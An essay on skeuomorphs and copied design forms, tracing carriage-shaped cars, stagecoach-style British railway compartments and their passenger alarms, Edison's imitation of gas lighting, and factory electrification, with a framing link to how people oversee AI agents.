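# How copying the form of older technology limited new products, from railway carriages to AI oversight

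## What a skeuomorph is, and when a copied form counts as a constraint

In 1886 the German engineer Gottlieb Daimler ordered a horse-drawn carriage from Wilhelm Wimpff & Sohn, a coachbuilder in Stuttgart, and installed a petrol engine in it. The four-wheeled vehicle looked like a carriage without its horse. *The First Four-Wheeled Daimler Motor Car (1886)*, from German History in Documents and Images, gives its top speed as 18 kilometres per hour. *Wagon assembly*, a company history page from Mercedes-Benz Group, describes it as essentially a light coach with an engine inside.

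Many new technologies first took the shape of what they replaced. Early railway carriages resembled stagecoaches, news sites resembled printed pages, and office computers had a desktop with folders and a wastebasket. There are usually several possible reasons for such borrowing besides the failure of imagination that critics often blame for delaying something better. The makers may have lacked the money or a component for anything else, a law may have required the old shape, or buyers may have refused a new one. Familiar forms have also helped people understand and accept inventions that would otherwise have puzzled them, so the benefits of a borrowed form can outweigh its drawbacks.

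The same question now applies to artificial intelligence. Companies present AI systems as chat partners, tools and employees, and people supervise them through screens and procedures that often imitate older ones. Some of these systems are AI agents, which use software or other tools to take actions over many steps rather than only answering in text. An oversight interface is the set of screens and procedures a person uses to watch, check, correct or stop an AI system. A safety control is any built-in means of preventing or limiting harm, such as a brake, an alarm cord, an AI model's refusal or a limit on what an agent may spend. Researchers can use evidence to examine whether familiar forms restrict what engineers build or how well people oversee it, just as they can examine whether the carriage restricted the car.

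### The word and its strict sense

The usual word for a borrowed form is *skeuomorph*. Henry Colley March, a British physician and amateur archaeologist, introduced it in "The meaning of ornament; or its archaeology and its psychology", a paper that the Lancashire and Cheshire Antiquarian Society lists in its volume for 1889. He built the word from the Greek *skeuos*, an implement or container, and *morphē*, shape. He reserved it for forms "demonstrably due to structure", and used zoomorph for ornament taken from animals and phyllomorph for ornament taken from plants. Anderson's *Word*, a short entry in the magazine *Kinfolk*, gives examples: a lion's foot on a chair leg is a zoomorph, a wrought-iron gate with leaves is a phyllomorph, and a basket pattern on a ceramic container is a skeuomorph.

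When March coined the word "skeuomorph", he also offered a theory of why such forms last. He thought people had fastened handles, built wattled roofs and woven mats for so long that the forms became part of them and produced "a mental craving or expectancy" (quoted in a Twitter thread by The Cultural Tutor, 2023).

In the strict sense, a skeuomorph is a feature that did a job in the older object and survives as decoration in the newer one. Early toolmakers tied stone heads to their shafts. When bronze heads with sockets replaced the stone ones, smiths engraved the pattern of the binding on the socket as decoration. The Cultural Tutor calls the triglyphs on Greek temples perhaps the best ancient example. These grooved blocks above the columns of a stone temple represent the ends of the beams in earlier wooden temples.

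Anthropologists soon took up the word "skeuomorph". Christopher Lowman, who has traced its history, cites Henry Balfour, the first curator of the Pitt Rivers Museum in Oxford. In 1893 Balfour described how Andaman Islanders, who had long used large shells as plates, also made wooden plates with decoration that recalled the shells. He and his contemporaries saw such sequences as stages in a single progression from "primitive" peoples up to Western Europe. Lowman rejects that ranking but still uses the word.

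That history is a reason for caution about any argument that links borrowed forms to slow progress. Painters of barkcloth in the Pacific long kept to the straight and angled lines that plaiting imposes on a mat, although curves are just as easy to paint on a smooth sheet of bark. They may have preferred those patterns, or they may have failed to see what the new material allowed, as a Victorian might have concluded. We cannot tell which from the cloth alone.

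### Why the strict sense is too narrow

The driver of a horse carriage sits high to see over the animals and handle the reins. A car with its driver in the same place has a seat copied from the carriage, but the seat is a working part. It carries the driver, raises the centre of gravity and determines where the steering gear goes. If copied forms ever held a technology back, they probably did so through working parts like this one, since a maker can usually remove an ornament without altering anything else. The strict sense of "skeuomorph", which covers only ornament, therefore leaves out the cases most likely to have limited a design.

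Several scholars have loosened the definition of a skeuomorph. In *Skeuomorphs, Pottery, and Technological Change* (2015), the anthropologist John Blitz defines skeuomorphs as copies of an artefact in a different material, and adds that the copy "may or may not have a utilitarian function". Shanks (2014), in *The Skeuomorph*, counts any design feature that moves from one material or medium into another. The art historian Kathryn Rudy allows for degrees. In *Skeuomorphs in Late Medieval Europe* (2019), she gives the example of the Moroccan tagine, a covered clay pot for cooking over charcoal. When butane gas arrived, makers turned to aluminium because it lasts longer, but they kept the shape of the clay pot, including structural features that are redundant in metal. The whole aluminium pot is a copy, and it still works for cooking. Rudy also asks when the car stopped being a horseless carriage,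 but doesn't answer.

People can copy a way of working as well as a shape. Taylor and Dell'Unto (2021), in *Skeuomorphism in Digital Archeological Practice*, looked at how excavators at Çatalhöyük in Turkey and Kämpinge in Sweden brought tablets, digital mapping and 3D recording into their fieldwork. They call the copied routines "skeuomorphs of practice" and lean towards seeing them as a help to change rather than a barrier, because imitating the old routine may be an essential part of how a profession gets a new technology under control before it changes its methods. Two excavations are too few to show how often copying helps. The idea is still useful because much of the supervision of AI agents consists of routines, such as asking permission or reporting to a manager, that people first developed for one another.

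### Skeuomorph, frame, interface metaphor and lock-in

In the looser sense, a skeuomorph is any form copied from a predecessor, whether or not it still has a function. It is a feature of the object itself, such as a hubcap pattern that imitates the spokes of an older wheel.

A frame is a way of presenting a new technology as something familiar. "Horseless carriage" is a frame, and would still be one if the car looked nothing like a carriage. An interface metaphor is a frame that designers build into a screen so that users can act on it. On a computer desktop, for example, a person puts a file into a folder or drags it to the wastebasket.

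Lock-in occurs when an old form persists because existing equipment, standards, skills or laws make it difficult or expensive to change, even if designers can imagine alternatives. A phone's on-screen keyboard could have its letters in any order, but English-language phones normally use the typewriter's QWERTY layout because their owners already know how to type on it.

Frames and lock-in are easy to confuse because a frame can turn into lock-in. A firm may copy an old form because nobody there thought of another, then buy machine tools, train staff and agree standards with suppliers to fit it. Twenty years later, its designers may see the fault but be unable to pay to fix it. A lack of imagination would explain the original choice but not why the firm still uses the form, and blaming it for both would lead to the wrong remedy. A good idea can loosen a frame, but ending lock-in takes money,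 new standards or a change in the law.

### The four-part test

A copied form counts as a constraint on design when four things hold:

1. The makers copied the old form.
2. A workable alternative existed.
3. The frame, and not something else, explains the choice.
4. Somebody lost something by it.

Two designs can look alike without one being copied from the other. March traced certain scroll patterns to wickerwork, in which a band winds in and out among a row of rods, but in south-eastern New Guinea a similar interlocking pattern developed from carved birds' heads. Designs can also look alike because they solve the same problem. Cars and carriages both have wheels because both have to roll.

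A workable alternative is one that the makers could have built and sold with the parts, materials and prices of their day. A product's distant descendants do not qualify. A modern saloon car, for example, was not a workable alternative for Daimler, whose engine produced 1.1 horsepower according to Mercedes-Benz's *Daimler Motor Carriage (1886)*.

The hardest thing to establish is usually why a maker copied an older form, as Daimler's purchase of a carriage illustrates. On a site about its art collection, Mercedes-Benz describes the carriage as a gift for Daimler's wife Emma that became a car after he installed a motor. On a shop page, Mercedes-Benz says the birthday was a cover story and Daimler had wanted another experimental vehicle for his engine all along. If the gift was real, the carriage shape was close to an accident. If Daimler was experimenting, he bought a ready-made body to test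 an engine in, which looks like a sensible way to save money. In neither version does he try and fail to picture a car without a carriage. Better evidence that an older form limits what makers can imagine would come from makers who had the money, parts and legal freedom to do otherwise and copied anyway, or from papers that record which designs they considered.

Finally, a copied form counts as a constraint only if its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. Blitz argues that copied forms help people accept new artefacts, partly because the familiar object's value carries over to the new one and partly because the copy evokes pleasant memories of the original. The benefit can also be more direct. Rudy describes a fifteenth-century English astrological manuscript with working parchment dials that imitate metal instruments. Metal dials would not have fitted inside the book, so the imitation gave readers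 something they could not otherwise have had.

### The test on a phone's shutter sound

Rudy, Lowman and Anderson all list the click of a phone camera as a skeuomorph. The click is clearly copied, since the phone plays a recording and has no mechanical shutter to make the sound. There were also clear alternatives. A phone could stay silent or play another tone, and Samsung lets owners of Galaxy phones turn the sound off, with exceptions for some models and carriers.

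Familiarity may well explain why a phone camera clicks rather than chimes, but there are other reasons for it to make a sound at all. Samsung points out that the sound lets people in the picture know they can stop smiling and may blink. In South Korea, the law required it as of 2023. PetaPixel's *Korean Smartphones Have Mandatory Shutter Sounds, 8 in 10 Want it Muted* (2023) traces the rule to the arrival of camera phones, when the authorities moved to stop people from secretly photographing others, typically under their clothing. It is less clear whether the law requires the sound in Japan. Tokyo Weekender refers to laws there, but also quotes a statement that attributes the sound to Japanese phone carriers' standards. Either kind of rule is a form of lock-in, because it keeps the sound in place whatever a designer would prefer.

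The shutter-sound rule inconveniences some South Koreans. Critics complain of the noise in quiet libraries and at live performances. In a 2023 online poll of 3,683 people by the country's anti-corruption commission, 85.4 per cent said the sound had inconvenienced them and 85.6 per cent wanted to be able to switch it off, according to Asia Business Daily's *Phone with 'Chalkak' Sound to Prevent Hidden Cameras*. People annoyed by the click had more reason to answer, so the figures probably overstate the annoyance in the country at large.

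The phone camera's shutter click, though a textbook skeuomorph, therefore doesn't count as a constraint. In South Korea the loss is real, but the law causes it, not the copied form. Where owners can mute their phones, imitation of older cameras may explain the click, but hardly anyone loses by it.

The Korean rule turned the imitation shutter sound into a safety control, since the noise is meant to warn the person being photographed. How well it protects people is disputed. Tokyo Weekender mentions apps that mute the sound, and Korean critics call the law ineffective.

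### Effects on designers and effects on users

A frame can have a designer effect, which changes what a product's makers think of building, and a user effect, which changes how people use, trust or check a product that is otherwise the same.

Suppose a firm decides to present an AI agent as an employee. In a designer effect, its engineers might give the agent a name, an inbox and a weekly report to a manager, but never consider a searchable record of every file it opened, because few managers ask that of a colleague. In a user effect, the engineers might build the same product under any description, but customers would check its work less often if it were called an "employee" than if it were called "software". That would be worrying if the agent makes mistakes.

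Researchers can test for a user effect directly by showing two randomly chosen groups the same product, with only the label or appearance changed, and comparing what people do. This isolates the effect of the change, though the result may not hold for someone who has used the product every day for a year.

A designer effect is harder to observe, because the evidence would be a product that nobody built. Historians have to look for it in letters, patents and rejected drawings, or in rival makers who started from a different model. Psychologists can give designers an example and count how many of its features, including its faults, reappear in their own designs. They call this tendency to copy design fixation. But these experiments are short, whereas an industry has years to change its habits, and competitors and customer complaints give it reasons to. A positive laboratory result makes a designer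 effect in history more plausible but doesn't show that one occurred.

A copied form can also help users while limiting designers. A notes program that looks like a pad of paper is easy for a beginner to understand, but its makers may never get beyond what paper can do. Evidence about one group is therefore of little use in judging the effect on the other. Sales figures for carriage-shaped cars show that buyers accepted the shape, but not whether engineers had thought of a different one. If a manufacturer had rejected a drawing of a lower car because it feared how customers would react, that would count against an effect on designers, because someone at the firm had already imagined the alternative.

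## Railway carriages built like stagecoaches, 1830 to the 1890s

Historians seldom know which designs a maker considered and rejected, but British railway carriages are a partial exception. In the 1860s and 1870s, members of Parliament, several of them railway directors, publicly debated why a passenger in danger could not call for help and whether the companies could build their trains differently.

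The first railway carriages were built like stagecoaches. In October 1825 the Stockton and Darlington Railway, in the north-east of England, began running the *Experiment*, a coach body with a door on each side and cast-iron wheels without springs. It cost £80, and the directors took out a hackney carriage licence to be sure they could legally run it. According to Railway Wonders of the World's *From Wooden Chariot to All-Steel Pullmans*, almost all the early carriages were built the same way, with outside luggage racks and a "boot" from which the guard worked the brakes. The Bluebell Railway's *The Development of the British Railway Carriage* explains that third-class passengers, who would have ridden outside on a stagecoach, got benches in open wagons.

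Builders soon set four or five coach-like boxes in a row on one frame. Each box was a compartment, with its own doors to the outside and no way through to the next. According to Shillam's *Carriage Keys and Claustrophobia*, guards locked first- and second-class passengers in their compartments between stops, and some travellers bought their own keys. The companies said they locked the doors to stop people jumping out, but *The Hull Packet*, a newspaper, thought they wanted to catch passengers who had not paid.

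Stagecoach passengers needed no alarm because they could shout to a driver a few feet away, who could pull up at the roadside. A railway passenger in the same sort of compartment might be ten vehicles behind the engine, moving at forty miles an hour, with no stop for the next eighty miles. Carriage builders copied the stagecoach's seats, doors and luggage racks, but passengers could no longer shout to the driver, and for decades most companies gave them no other way to raise the alarm.

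### Fires, derailments and assaults

Much of what follows comes from Charles Francis Adams, a Massachusetts railroad commissioner for ten years. In *Notes on Railroad Accidents*, Adams (1879) admits drawing on newspapers, but he also quotes official circulars at length. He wrote partly to promote wider use of four safety devices, including a train brake, so his scorn for managers who resisted such devices should be discounted somewhat.

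In 1836 an axle broke on the Liverpool and Manchester line, and a train went down a twenty-foot embankment. The passengers could not get out because the guards had locked the doors. By luck nobody died. In 1842, on the line from Versailles to Paris, an axle broke on the first of two locomotives, and three carriages with locked doors piled up on the burning wreck. Some passengers escaped where the sides had split open, but 52 or 53 people died.

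Locked doors trapped people after a crash, and passengers who saw trouble coming had no signal to warn the crew. In December 1857, after two train fires, the Board of Trade, the government department that dealt with railway safety, wrote to the companies. It had counted 26 cases since the beginning of 1854 in which it judged that a means of communication would probably have prevented the accident or some of its consequences. None of the 26 had killed many people, and Adams says the managers saw no need to act.

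Assaults frightened the public more. In July 1863 a man with a clasp-knife attacked a Mr Warland in a compartment of the Liverpool to London express. Warland and a friend had to fight him and hold him down until the train reached Camden Town. In August 1864 a delirious man tried to climb out of a window on the way to Peterborough, and his fellow passengers tied him to a seat. Meanwhile, people in the next compartments shouted "stop the train" and passed the word from carriage to carriage, but it never reached the guard.

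The best-known case came on 9 July 1864, when Franz Müller robbed and fatally injured Thomas Briggs, a bank's chief clerk, in a first-class compartment on the North London Railway. Two bank clerks got in at Hackney and found the cushions covered in blood. A train driver found Briggs on the line, and Briggs died the following night. According to the British Transport Police, it was the first murder on a British railway.

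The Board of Trade sent another circular that month, which Adams dates to 30 July. He takes its remark about recent crimes to refer to Briggs. The minister responsible, Thomas Milner Gibson, told Parliament that he had written to the companies on 7 July, two days before the murder. If both men meant the same letter, one date is wrong. If Gibson's is right, the Board was already pressing the companies before Briggs died.

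### What the companies said against an alarm

The companies passed the question to the Railway Clearing House, in effect a conference of their managers, which set up a committee and invited inventions. It received 196 and recommended none for general use. In a parliamentary debate in May 1865, recorded in Hansard, a railway chairman defended that result. He said a nervous passenger might stop a train where there were no signals and put everyone aboard in danger. Gibson explained that the next train might run into the stopped one. The guard could not go and look first because he would have to edge along a footboard outside a moving carriage, and guards in Belgium died doing so every year.

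These objections were serious, and the worry about false alarms was sincere. Because the guard could not walk through the train, he would learn from a signal only that something was wrong somewhere on board. He would have to either ignore it or stop the train without knowing the cause.

George Bentinck, a Norfolk MP, replied that builders could give up a little space and let the guard walk from carriage to carriage, which he called "a mere question of expense". Two years later Lewis Dillwyn, a railway director, agreed that a guard could pass along the train, but said the companies would then have to provide "new rolling stock altogether", as Hansard records. In the same debate Stephen Cave, speaking for the Board of Trade, pointed out that a guard in America or on the Continent could go straight to the carriage where the alarm was raised, so an alarm would do less good in England.

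Other speakers thought the directors were stalling. One reported that the South Eastern Railway already had a working system. Another said that if Parliament left the matter to directors, it "might wait till doomsday". Opponents of the bill tried twice to halt the committee's work and lost both votes, 72 to 35 and 65 to 21.

### The cord that failed

Section 22 of the *Regulation of Railways Act 1868* required every passenger train that ran more than twenty miles without stopping to have an efficient means, approved by the Board of Trade, for passengers to alert the train's staff. A company that failed to comply faced a penalty of up to £10, and a passenger who raised the alarm without good cause faced one of up to £5. The British Transport Police's history overstates the change when it says that Briggs's murder put communication cords in all carriages. The Act would not have covered Briggs's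 own train, which took 21 minutes from Fenchurch Street to Hackney.

Most companies chose a cord that ran along the outside of the train, under the roof gutter, to a bell in the guard's van. In April 1869, according to Hansard, a member asked why the Board had approved a rope outside the carriages, which passengers could apparently reach only through the window, when it could have run inside. William Hodgson had already argued in 1867 that a cord went slack on curves, and he used this as a reason to have no law at all.

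The cord failed as he had said it would. In 1871 a Mr Galloway pulled it about twenty times after leaving Blisworth, while a man in his compartment "went mad", and then had to fight him all the way to Rugby. By June 1872, according to Hansard, the Board considered the cord largely a failure, and in July it announced it would withdraw its approval from January 1873. Bad equipment still stayed in use. Adams reports that early in 1878 a prisoner dived out of a train window near Sheffield and hung by one foot for two miles while other passengers pulled the cord without result.

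A better system than the cord was available, even for trains of closed compartments. A member who opposed the cord told the Commons in August 1869 that a Mr Deacon's apparatus on the South Eastern had failed only three times in 500 uses and seven times in another 714. He was an advocate, but his figures give a failure rate below one per cent. By 1871, according to Hansard, the Board had approved electric systems for the South Eastern and the South Western, and ropes for most other companies. Electric signals were awkward on lines where staff often divided the trains, as a minister explained in Hansard in 1873. The Board could not impose them anyway, because the 1868 Act let it approve or reject the companies' proposals but not propose a system itself.

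### Shipton, 1874

On Christmas Eve 1874 a crowded Great Western train from Paddington to Birkenhead left Oxford with an old carriage added behind its two engines. Near Shipton-on-Cherwell a metal tyre on one of the old carriage's wheels broke. According to *A Christmas Railway Tragedy* (Hobson, 2009), some passengers and a guard noticed the vibration and tried to signal to the drivers, but one of the drivers noticed the problem only as the carriage began to break up. Thirty-four people died.

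Hobson lists poor communication among the secondary causes, along with the lack of continuous brakes, which act on every carriage at once. The lack of brakes probably mattered more. Adams explains that the drivers reversed their engines and braked as hard as they could, so the carriages behind crushed the derailed one against the locomotives. He thinks the train would probably have held together if they had slowed gently. An earlier warning would have helped only if it had led them to slow that way. Companies could have fitted continuous brakes to compartment carriages as easily as to any other kind.

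The inquiry showed that, six years after Parliament had made an alarm compulsory, the general managers of the leading railways did not think one "at all required, or likely to be useful or successful". Adams says the deaths at Shipton slowly led railways to adopt brakes but did not change the argument about alarms. The *Regulation of Railways Act 1889* set out requirements for brakes that worked on every vehicle and came on automatically if they failed.

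### American cars and their stoves

American builders made long open cars, and people could walk from one to the next. A cord through the train rang a bell for the engineer. Adams thought the cord protected passengers so completely that American managers hardly thought about this type of accident. But in February 1874 a coach caught fire on the Great Western Railroad of Canada, where for some reason nobody had connected the cord to the locomotive. The train ran two miles before it stopped, and eight passengers died.

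Scientific American's *Connection on English Railway Trains* (1869) mocked the English for still locking passengers in "cushioned and upholstered cells". It repeated an American newspaper's explanation that British companies expected young gentlemen to pull the alarm cord for fun, though nobody did so in America. The article is more teasing than evidence, but it suggests that the companies' fear of false alarms was sincere.

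American railway cars also copied an older form. The historian Wolfgang Schivelbusch, whose argument *hidden europe* magazine summarises, traces the European compartment to the horse-drawn coach and the American car to the open cabins of riverboats. The Americans happened to copy a vehicle in which people already walked about.

American cars had their own dangers. In December 1867 the last car of an express, which had a lit iron stove at each end, fell from a bridge at Angola, New York. Only three people in it survived, and about 41 died, most of them burned. Adams thought stoves killed far more people in America than the lack of alarms did in England. English passengers kept warm with cans of hot water, which went cold but could not set fire to a carriage.

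Adams also traced an American fault back to the stagecoach. The first train on the Mohawk Valley road, in 1831, was a string of coach bodies joined by slack chains, and it jerked so badly that passengers wedged fence rails between the cars. Later builders raised the car bodies but hung the couplings below the floor timbers, so that new cars would still couple to old ones. In a collision, one car could then slide over another's floor and into it, which railwaymen called telescoping. Builders went on making cars this way for thirty years, until Ezra Miller's platform brought the floor timbers back into line with the couplings. Adams blames telescoping and swaying for at least half the deaths and injuries of those decades, but gives no figures to support the estimate. The design lasted partly because new cars had to fit those already in service and partly out of habit, as mechanics insisted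 for years that Miller's trains would be impossible to start.

### How much the form explains

British carriages clearly meet three parts of the four-part test. Their makers copied the stagecoach. Alternatives existed, including the open American car, a signal that worked in compartments, and a saloon that Isambard Brunel built for the Great Western as early as 1838. The design also harmed passengers, though it led to fewer deaths than the outcry over Briggs's murder might suggest.

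The compartment and the missing alarm need separate explanations. Well-to-do travellers liked the compartment's privacy, and the layout fitted more seats into the same floor space and let people board quickly through a door for every compartment. The stagecoach probably explains why the first builders chose compartments, since coach bodies were what they knew. It doesn't explain why the companies kept them in the 1860s. By then members of Parliament were describing a walk-through train in debate, and in 1865 two Bristol men, William Chubb and Solomon Fry, patented a way to join carriages by an internal corridor. The obstacle was the cost of replacing the rolling stock, so this was lock-in rather than designers being limited by a familiar form.

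Carriages lacked an alarm mainly because of how the companies were managed. The carriages' form made the problem harder, because a guard who could not reach the passenger could not check a signal before stopping the train. But the South Eastern and the South Western faced the same difficulty and adopted better apparatus. Other companies adopted a cord whose faults a member had described to the Commons before the Act passed, and they suffered little when it failed.

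### The side corridor

In 1875 the Midland Railway introduced Pullman cars, which were open saloons on the American pattern. The side corridor came later as a compromise, with a passage down one side of the carriage and the compartments kept on the other. According to Songs from the Age of Steam, the Great Western ran the first train with a corridor throughout in 1892, between Paddington and Birkenhead. This was the service on which the Shipton passengers had died.

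Safety seems to have had little to do with when companies adopted corridors. The Bluebell Railway's history explains that a corridor let a whole carriage share one or two lavatories, and that linking the corridors became worthwhile once trains had restaurant cars. For short commuter journeys, companies went on building closed compartments into the 1950s. By the 1960s railway managers preferred open carriages, partly because they worried about passengers being shut in with an unsavoury stranger. New open carriages still had a row of doors down each side until the 1970s, and the sliding-door carriages that followed take rather longer to load.

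## Electric light and the electric factory, 1879 to the 1930s

The first railway builders copied the stagecoach because they knew coach bodies, whereas Thomas Edison deliberately studied gas lighting before copying it. In 1878, when he had little more than the idea of a working bulb, he walked the streets and filled hundreds of notebook pages on how customers used gas and how companies metered it, according to the history magazine Commonplace. He had a practical lamp in 1879 and began selling current in 1882.

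A year later an American manufacturer probably became the first to drive machinery with an electric motor. Many factory owners then replaced the steam engine with a motor but kept the engine's overhead shafts and belts, a choice that looks much less clever than Edison's imitation of gas.

### Edison's imitation of gas

Gas had lit the major American cities for more than fifty years, and the gas companies were very profitable and politically entrenched, as Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Edison and the Electric Light (A)* explains. The electric light then in use was the arc lamp, which was far too bright for a parlour. It gave about 4,000 candlepower, against ten or twenty for a gaslight, according to Invention & Technology's *New Light on Edison's Light*. Edison wanted to divide electric light into units small enough for a room.

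In 2001 Andrew Hargadon and Yellowlees Douglas argued that Edison also made his electric lighting system resemble gas lighting so that people would accept it. They called this robust design. AcaWiki's summary of their article, *When innovations meet institutions*, quotes their definition: the details of a robust design are "immediately effective in locating the novel product or process within the familiar world", but they leave room for the product and people's understanding of it to change later. A designer therefore presents some features as familiar and others as new, and hides the rest. Hargadon's *Designing the Revolution* (2013) argues more broadly that an innovation's fate depends less on technical superiority than on the details of its design.

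According to AcaWiki's summary of the article, Edison copied gas lighting in four ways. He generated electricity centrally, made lamps of similar brightness, set up his business legally as a gas company, and used meters like gas meters at enormous expense. One Useful Thing's *The 13 Watt Light Bulb and the Bulldozer on the Falcon*, a popular account of the same article, adds lampshades and buried wires.

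Edison's staff clearly matched the brightness of gaslight on purpose, and this is the best-documented similarity because they wrote down their calculations. In a notebook entry of about 25 September 1880, published by the Thomas A. Edison Papers project, his assistant Francis Upton worked out that one horsepower would run eight lamps of 16 candles each, or ten of 12. The project's editors think Edison took 16 candles as the light that customers would expect from a clean, well-adjusted gas burner. Upton noted that everyone was satisfied "when told that it is giving a good gas jet".

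One Useful Thing says that a gas flame equalled a 12-watt bulb and that Edison limited his own bulbs to 13 watts, but the 13-watt figure is wrong. A horsepower is 746 watts, so Upton's 16-candle lamp drew about 93 watts and his 12-candle lamp about 75. The figure can only be an attempt to give the lamp's brightness as the wattage of some later bulb.

Upton also priced the light as if it were gas. He treated each lamp as equivalent to a burner that used five cubic feet an hour, so 10,000 lamps burning for 600 hours each would replace 30 million cubic feet of gas. At $1.50 per thousand cubic feet, the company would take in $45,000, the figure in his notebook. Power would cost $15,000 and the lamps $3,500, leaving a profit of $26,500.

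Edison's calculations also give a financial reason for modest brightness, apart from any wish to reassure customers. Over its life a 16-candle lamp would cost the company $1.85 and a 12-candle lamp $1.55. If customers accepted the dimmer lamp as equal to a good gas jet, the company kept the 30-cent difference. In the same entry Edison added in his own hand that 12 candles of electric light were worth at least 16 to 18 of gas, because gas burners in use never gave as much light as they did in tests.

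The lampshade is a weaker example because shades were useful on electric lamps too. A shade hides a glaring filament, and Upton counted on certain "devices", most likely shades or reflectors, to make the lamp's light more effective. According to One Useful Thing, though, shades had kept gas flames from sputtering and had no use on an electric lamp, which would make Edison's a skeuomorph in the strict sense.

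The meter and the buried mains caused Edison trouble. He had no satisfactory meter at first and gave away the first six months of current, according to One Useful Thing, and the underground wires often failed or leaked. He could have charged a flat fee per lamp, but customers would then have had no reason to switch their lamps off, so any seller of electricity would have wanted to measure its use. He could also have hung the wires on poles, as telegraph companies did, but burying them kept people away from live conductors. Few customers can have read the gas-company charter, and its purpose was probably legal, since a firm needed legal power to dig up the streets.

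It is also hard to tell how much the resemblance to gas helped. One Useful Thing says New York had basically switched to electric light by 1892, but gas companies went on lighting homes well into the twentieth century. Hargadon and Douglas contrast Edison's success with two failures, his own early phonograph and the online service Prodigy, which they think were too unfamiliar for people to know what to do with. But the early phonograph had other faults, such as recording on tinfoil that wore out after a few playings. To isolate the effect of familiarity, someone would have had to sell the same electric light in two versions, only one of which resembled gas.

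### What physics and cost decided

The engineer Walter Vincenti thought scholars of technology were paying too little attention to the physical world. *The Technical Shaping of Technology* (Vincenti, 1995) uses Edison's lighting system as its example. Vincenti accepts that the basic decision behind a design may be social, but he argues that once an inventor has made it, physics and cost can leave little or no choice about important parts of the solution.

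Suppose Edison has decided to supply many small lamps that customers can turn on or off separately, as with gas. The lamps then have to be wired in parallel across the two mains, so that switching one off leaves the others on. If a lamp needs power *P* and the mains supply it at voltage *V*, the current is *P/V*. The heat lost in the wires rises with the square of the current. To keep that loss to a fixed share of the power, the cross-sectional area of the copper wire must be proportional to 1/*V*², so doubling the voltage cuts the copper needed to a quarter.

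Copper was expensive, so Edison needed a fairly high voltage, which required a lamp with high resistance. A lamp's resistance is its voltage squared divided by its power. At 110 volts, roughly what Edison used, a 93-watt lamp must have a resistance of about 130 ohms. A thick carbon rod has far less, so the filament had to be long and very thin, unlike any part of a gas burner.

Vincenti admits that he reasons with hindsight, as a modern engineer, whereas Edison and his staff had to discover the constraints as they went along. His argument therefore shows which designs could have worked but not what Edison was thinking when he chose among them.

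Vincenti's account and robust design mostly explain different parts of the system. Physics explains the filament and the wiring, which customers never thought about, while the imitation of gas explains much of what they saw and paid for. Both explain the central station, because it resembled a gasworks and because large steam engines used fuel much more efficiently than small ones. Some firms ran their own generators instead, but this would have suited few households.

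Edison's research on gas is equally ambiguous. In *Technical Note*, an 1879 entry, Upton recorded gas prices in England and listed what public lamps should do, such as burn steadily and light easily. He also complained of badly designed street lamps with useless ornament. These are the notes of someone who wanted to beat gas on price and quality, but a firm would need much the same research to imitate gas.

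Imitating gas lighting does not seem to have limited later uses of electricity. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the Edison Electric Light Company encouraged customers to run motors, because factories would use current by day and lamps would use it by night. By late 1886, American cities had 250 motors of 0.5 to 15 horsepower made by Frank Sprague, a former Edison employee. A system that resembled gas lighting to its first customers was driving machinery four years after it opened, which is the kind of flexibility Hargadon and Douglas had in mind.

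### The motor in the engine's place

Before electricity, a factory usually had one large steam engine or water wheel. It turned a line shaft, an iron or steel rod about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter countershafts, and more belts ran down from these to the machines. To start a machine, a worker pulled a lever that engaged a clutch or slid the belt from a freely spinning pulley to one that drove the machine.

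Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. Belts ran between floors through holes in the ceiling, and fire could spread through the same holes. The shafting turned from morning until night even if only a few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole room or the entire factory. A large plant might have thousands of feet of shafts and belts, and thousands of drip oilers that workers had to fill every day.

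The first factory owners to install electric motors usually changed only what turned the line shaft. At the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the motors stood in the basement near the engines they had replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. The power came by overhead line from a dam upriver at Baltic.

The purchase was sensible because the mill got distant water power and had to alter only one end of its machinery. Steam was still cheaper for a large factory without such a source. In 1891 the engineer Louis Bell reported that electricity usually beat steam for users who needed little power, but in big plants it paid only if somebody could generate it more cheaply elsewhere.

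### Group drive and unit drive

In the same year another engineer, H. C. Spaulding, pointed out that owners were losing much of their power to friction in the shafts, all of which turned however few machines were at work. He proposed dividing a factory's machines into groups, each with its own motor and short line shaft, an arrangement known as group drive. General Electric was soon using it at its works in Schenectady, New York, where 43 motors turned 5,260 feet of shafting, or about 120 feet each.

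Suppliers still disagreed about how factories should use electric motors. In 1893, when a textile mill in Columbia, South Carolina, asked for bids, Westinghouse and Siemens-Halske both offered large motors to turn the line shafts. S. B. Paine of General Electric offered seventeen 65-horsepower motors, each of which would drive a group of machines. The motors would hang from the ceiling, where they would take up no floor space. They used alternating current, so they would not spark in air full of lint, and with less shafting there would be less dirt. The mill accepted Paine's bid, although it was the most expensive.

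Group drive also changed factory buildings. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory in Middletown, Connecticut, with six wings at right angles to the main block. Turning the shafts in those wings by belt from a single engine would have been very awkward. Group drive also let an owner stop one group of machines without stopping the others, and a broken shaft halted only one shop.

Unit drive removed the shafts altogether by giving every machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work and move one without disturbing the rest. Without belts overhead, they could put cranes, lights and skylights anywhere in the building. The roof had less weight to carry, so the building could be lighter and cheaper.

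Electric drive saved energy, but these changes in layout mattered more. In the old factories, turning the shafts alone took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent, and unit drive sometimes almost doubled overall efficiency at full load. But fuel was only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of a product's cost, so higher output was worth more than the fuel saved. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summed up manufacturers' reports that electric drive often raised production by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and workers.

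A large drawback of unit drive was the number and size of the motors it needed. The machines in a group seldom all needed full power at once, so a shared motor could be sized for the average load plus a margin. A motor that drove a single machine had to meet that machine's peak load. Unit drive therefore often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive. Alternating-current motors were cheaper and simpler than direct-current ones, but nobody could vary their speed efficiently, and many machine tools needed several speeds. The tools also came with pulleys for belts. In 1904 the engineer F. B. Duncan called for a "complete re-design" of machine tools around the motor, but a 1928 textbook still described only a trend in that direction.

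### Why factories kept the shafts

Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power capacity for driving American factory machinery in 1899, about 25 per cent in 1909, 53 per cent in 1919 and 78 per cent in 1929. These figures cover motors of every kind, including those that turned old line shafts. Nobody collected figures on how factories distributed power, so Devine relies on textbooks, engineering debates and the design of machine tools to conclude that unit drive became the usual method only after the First World War, more than thirty years after the first factory motor.

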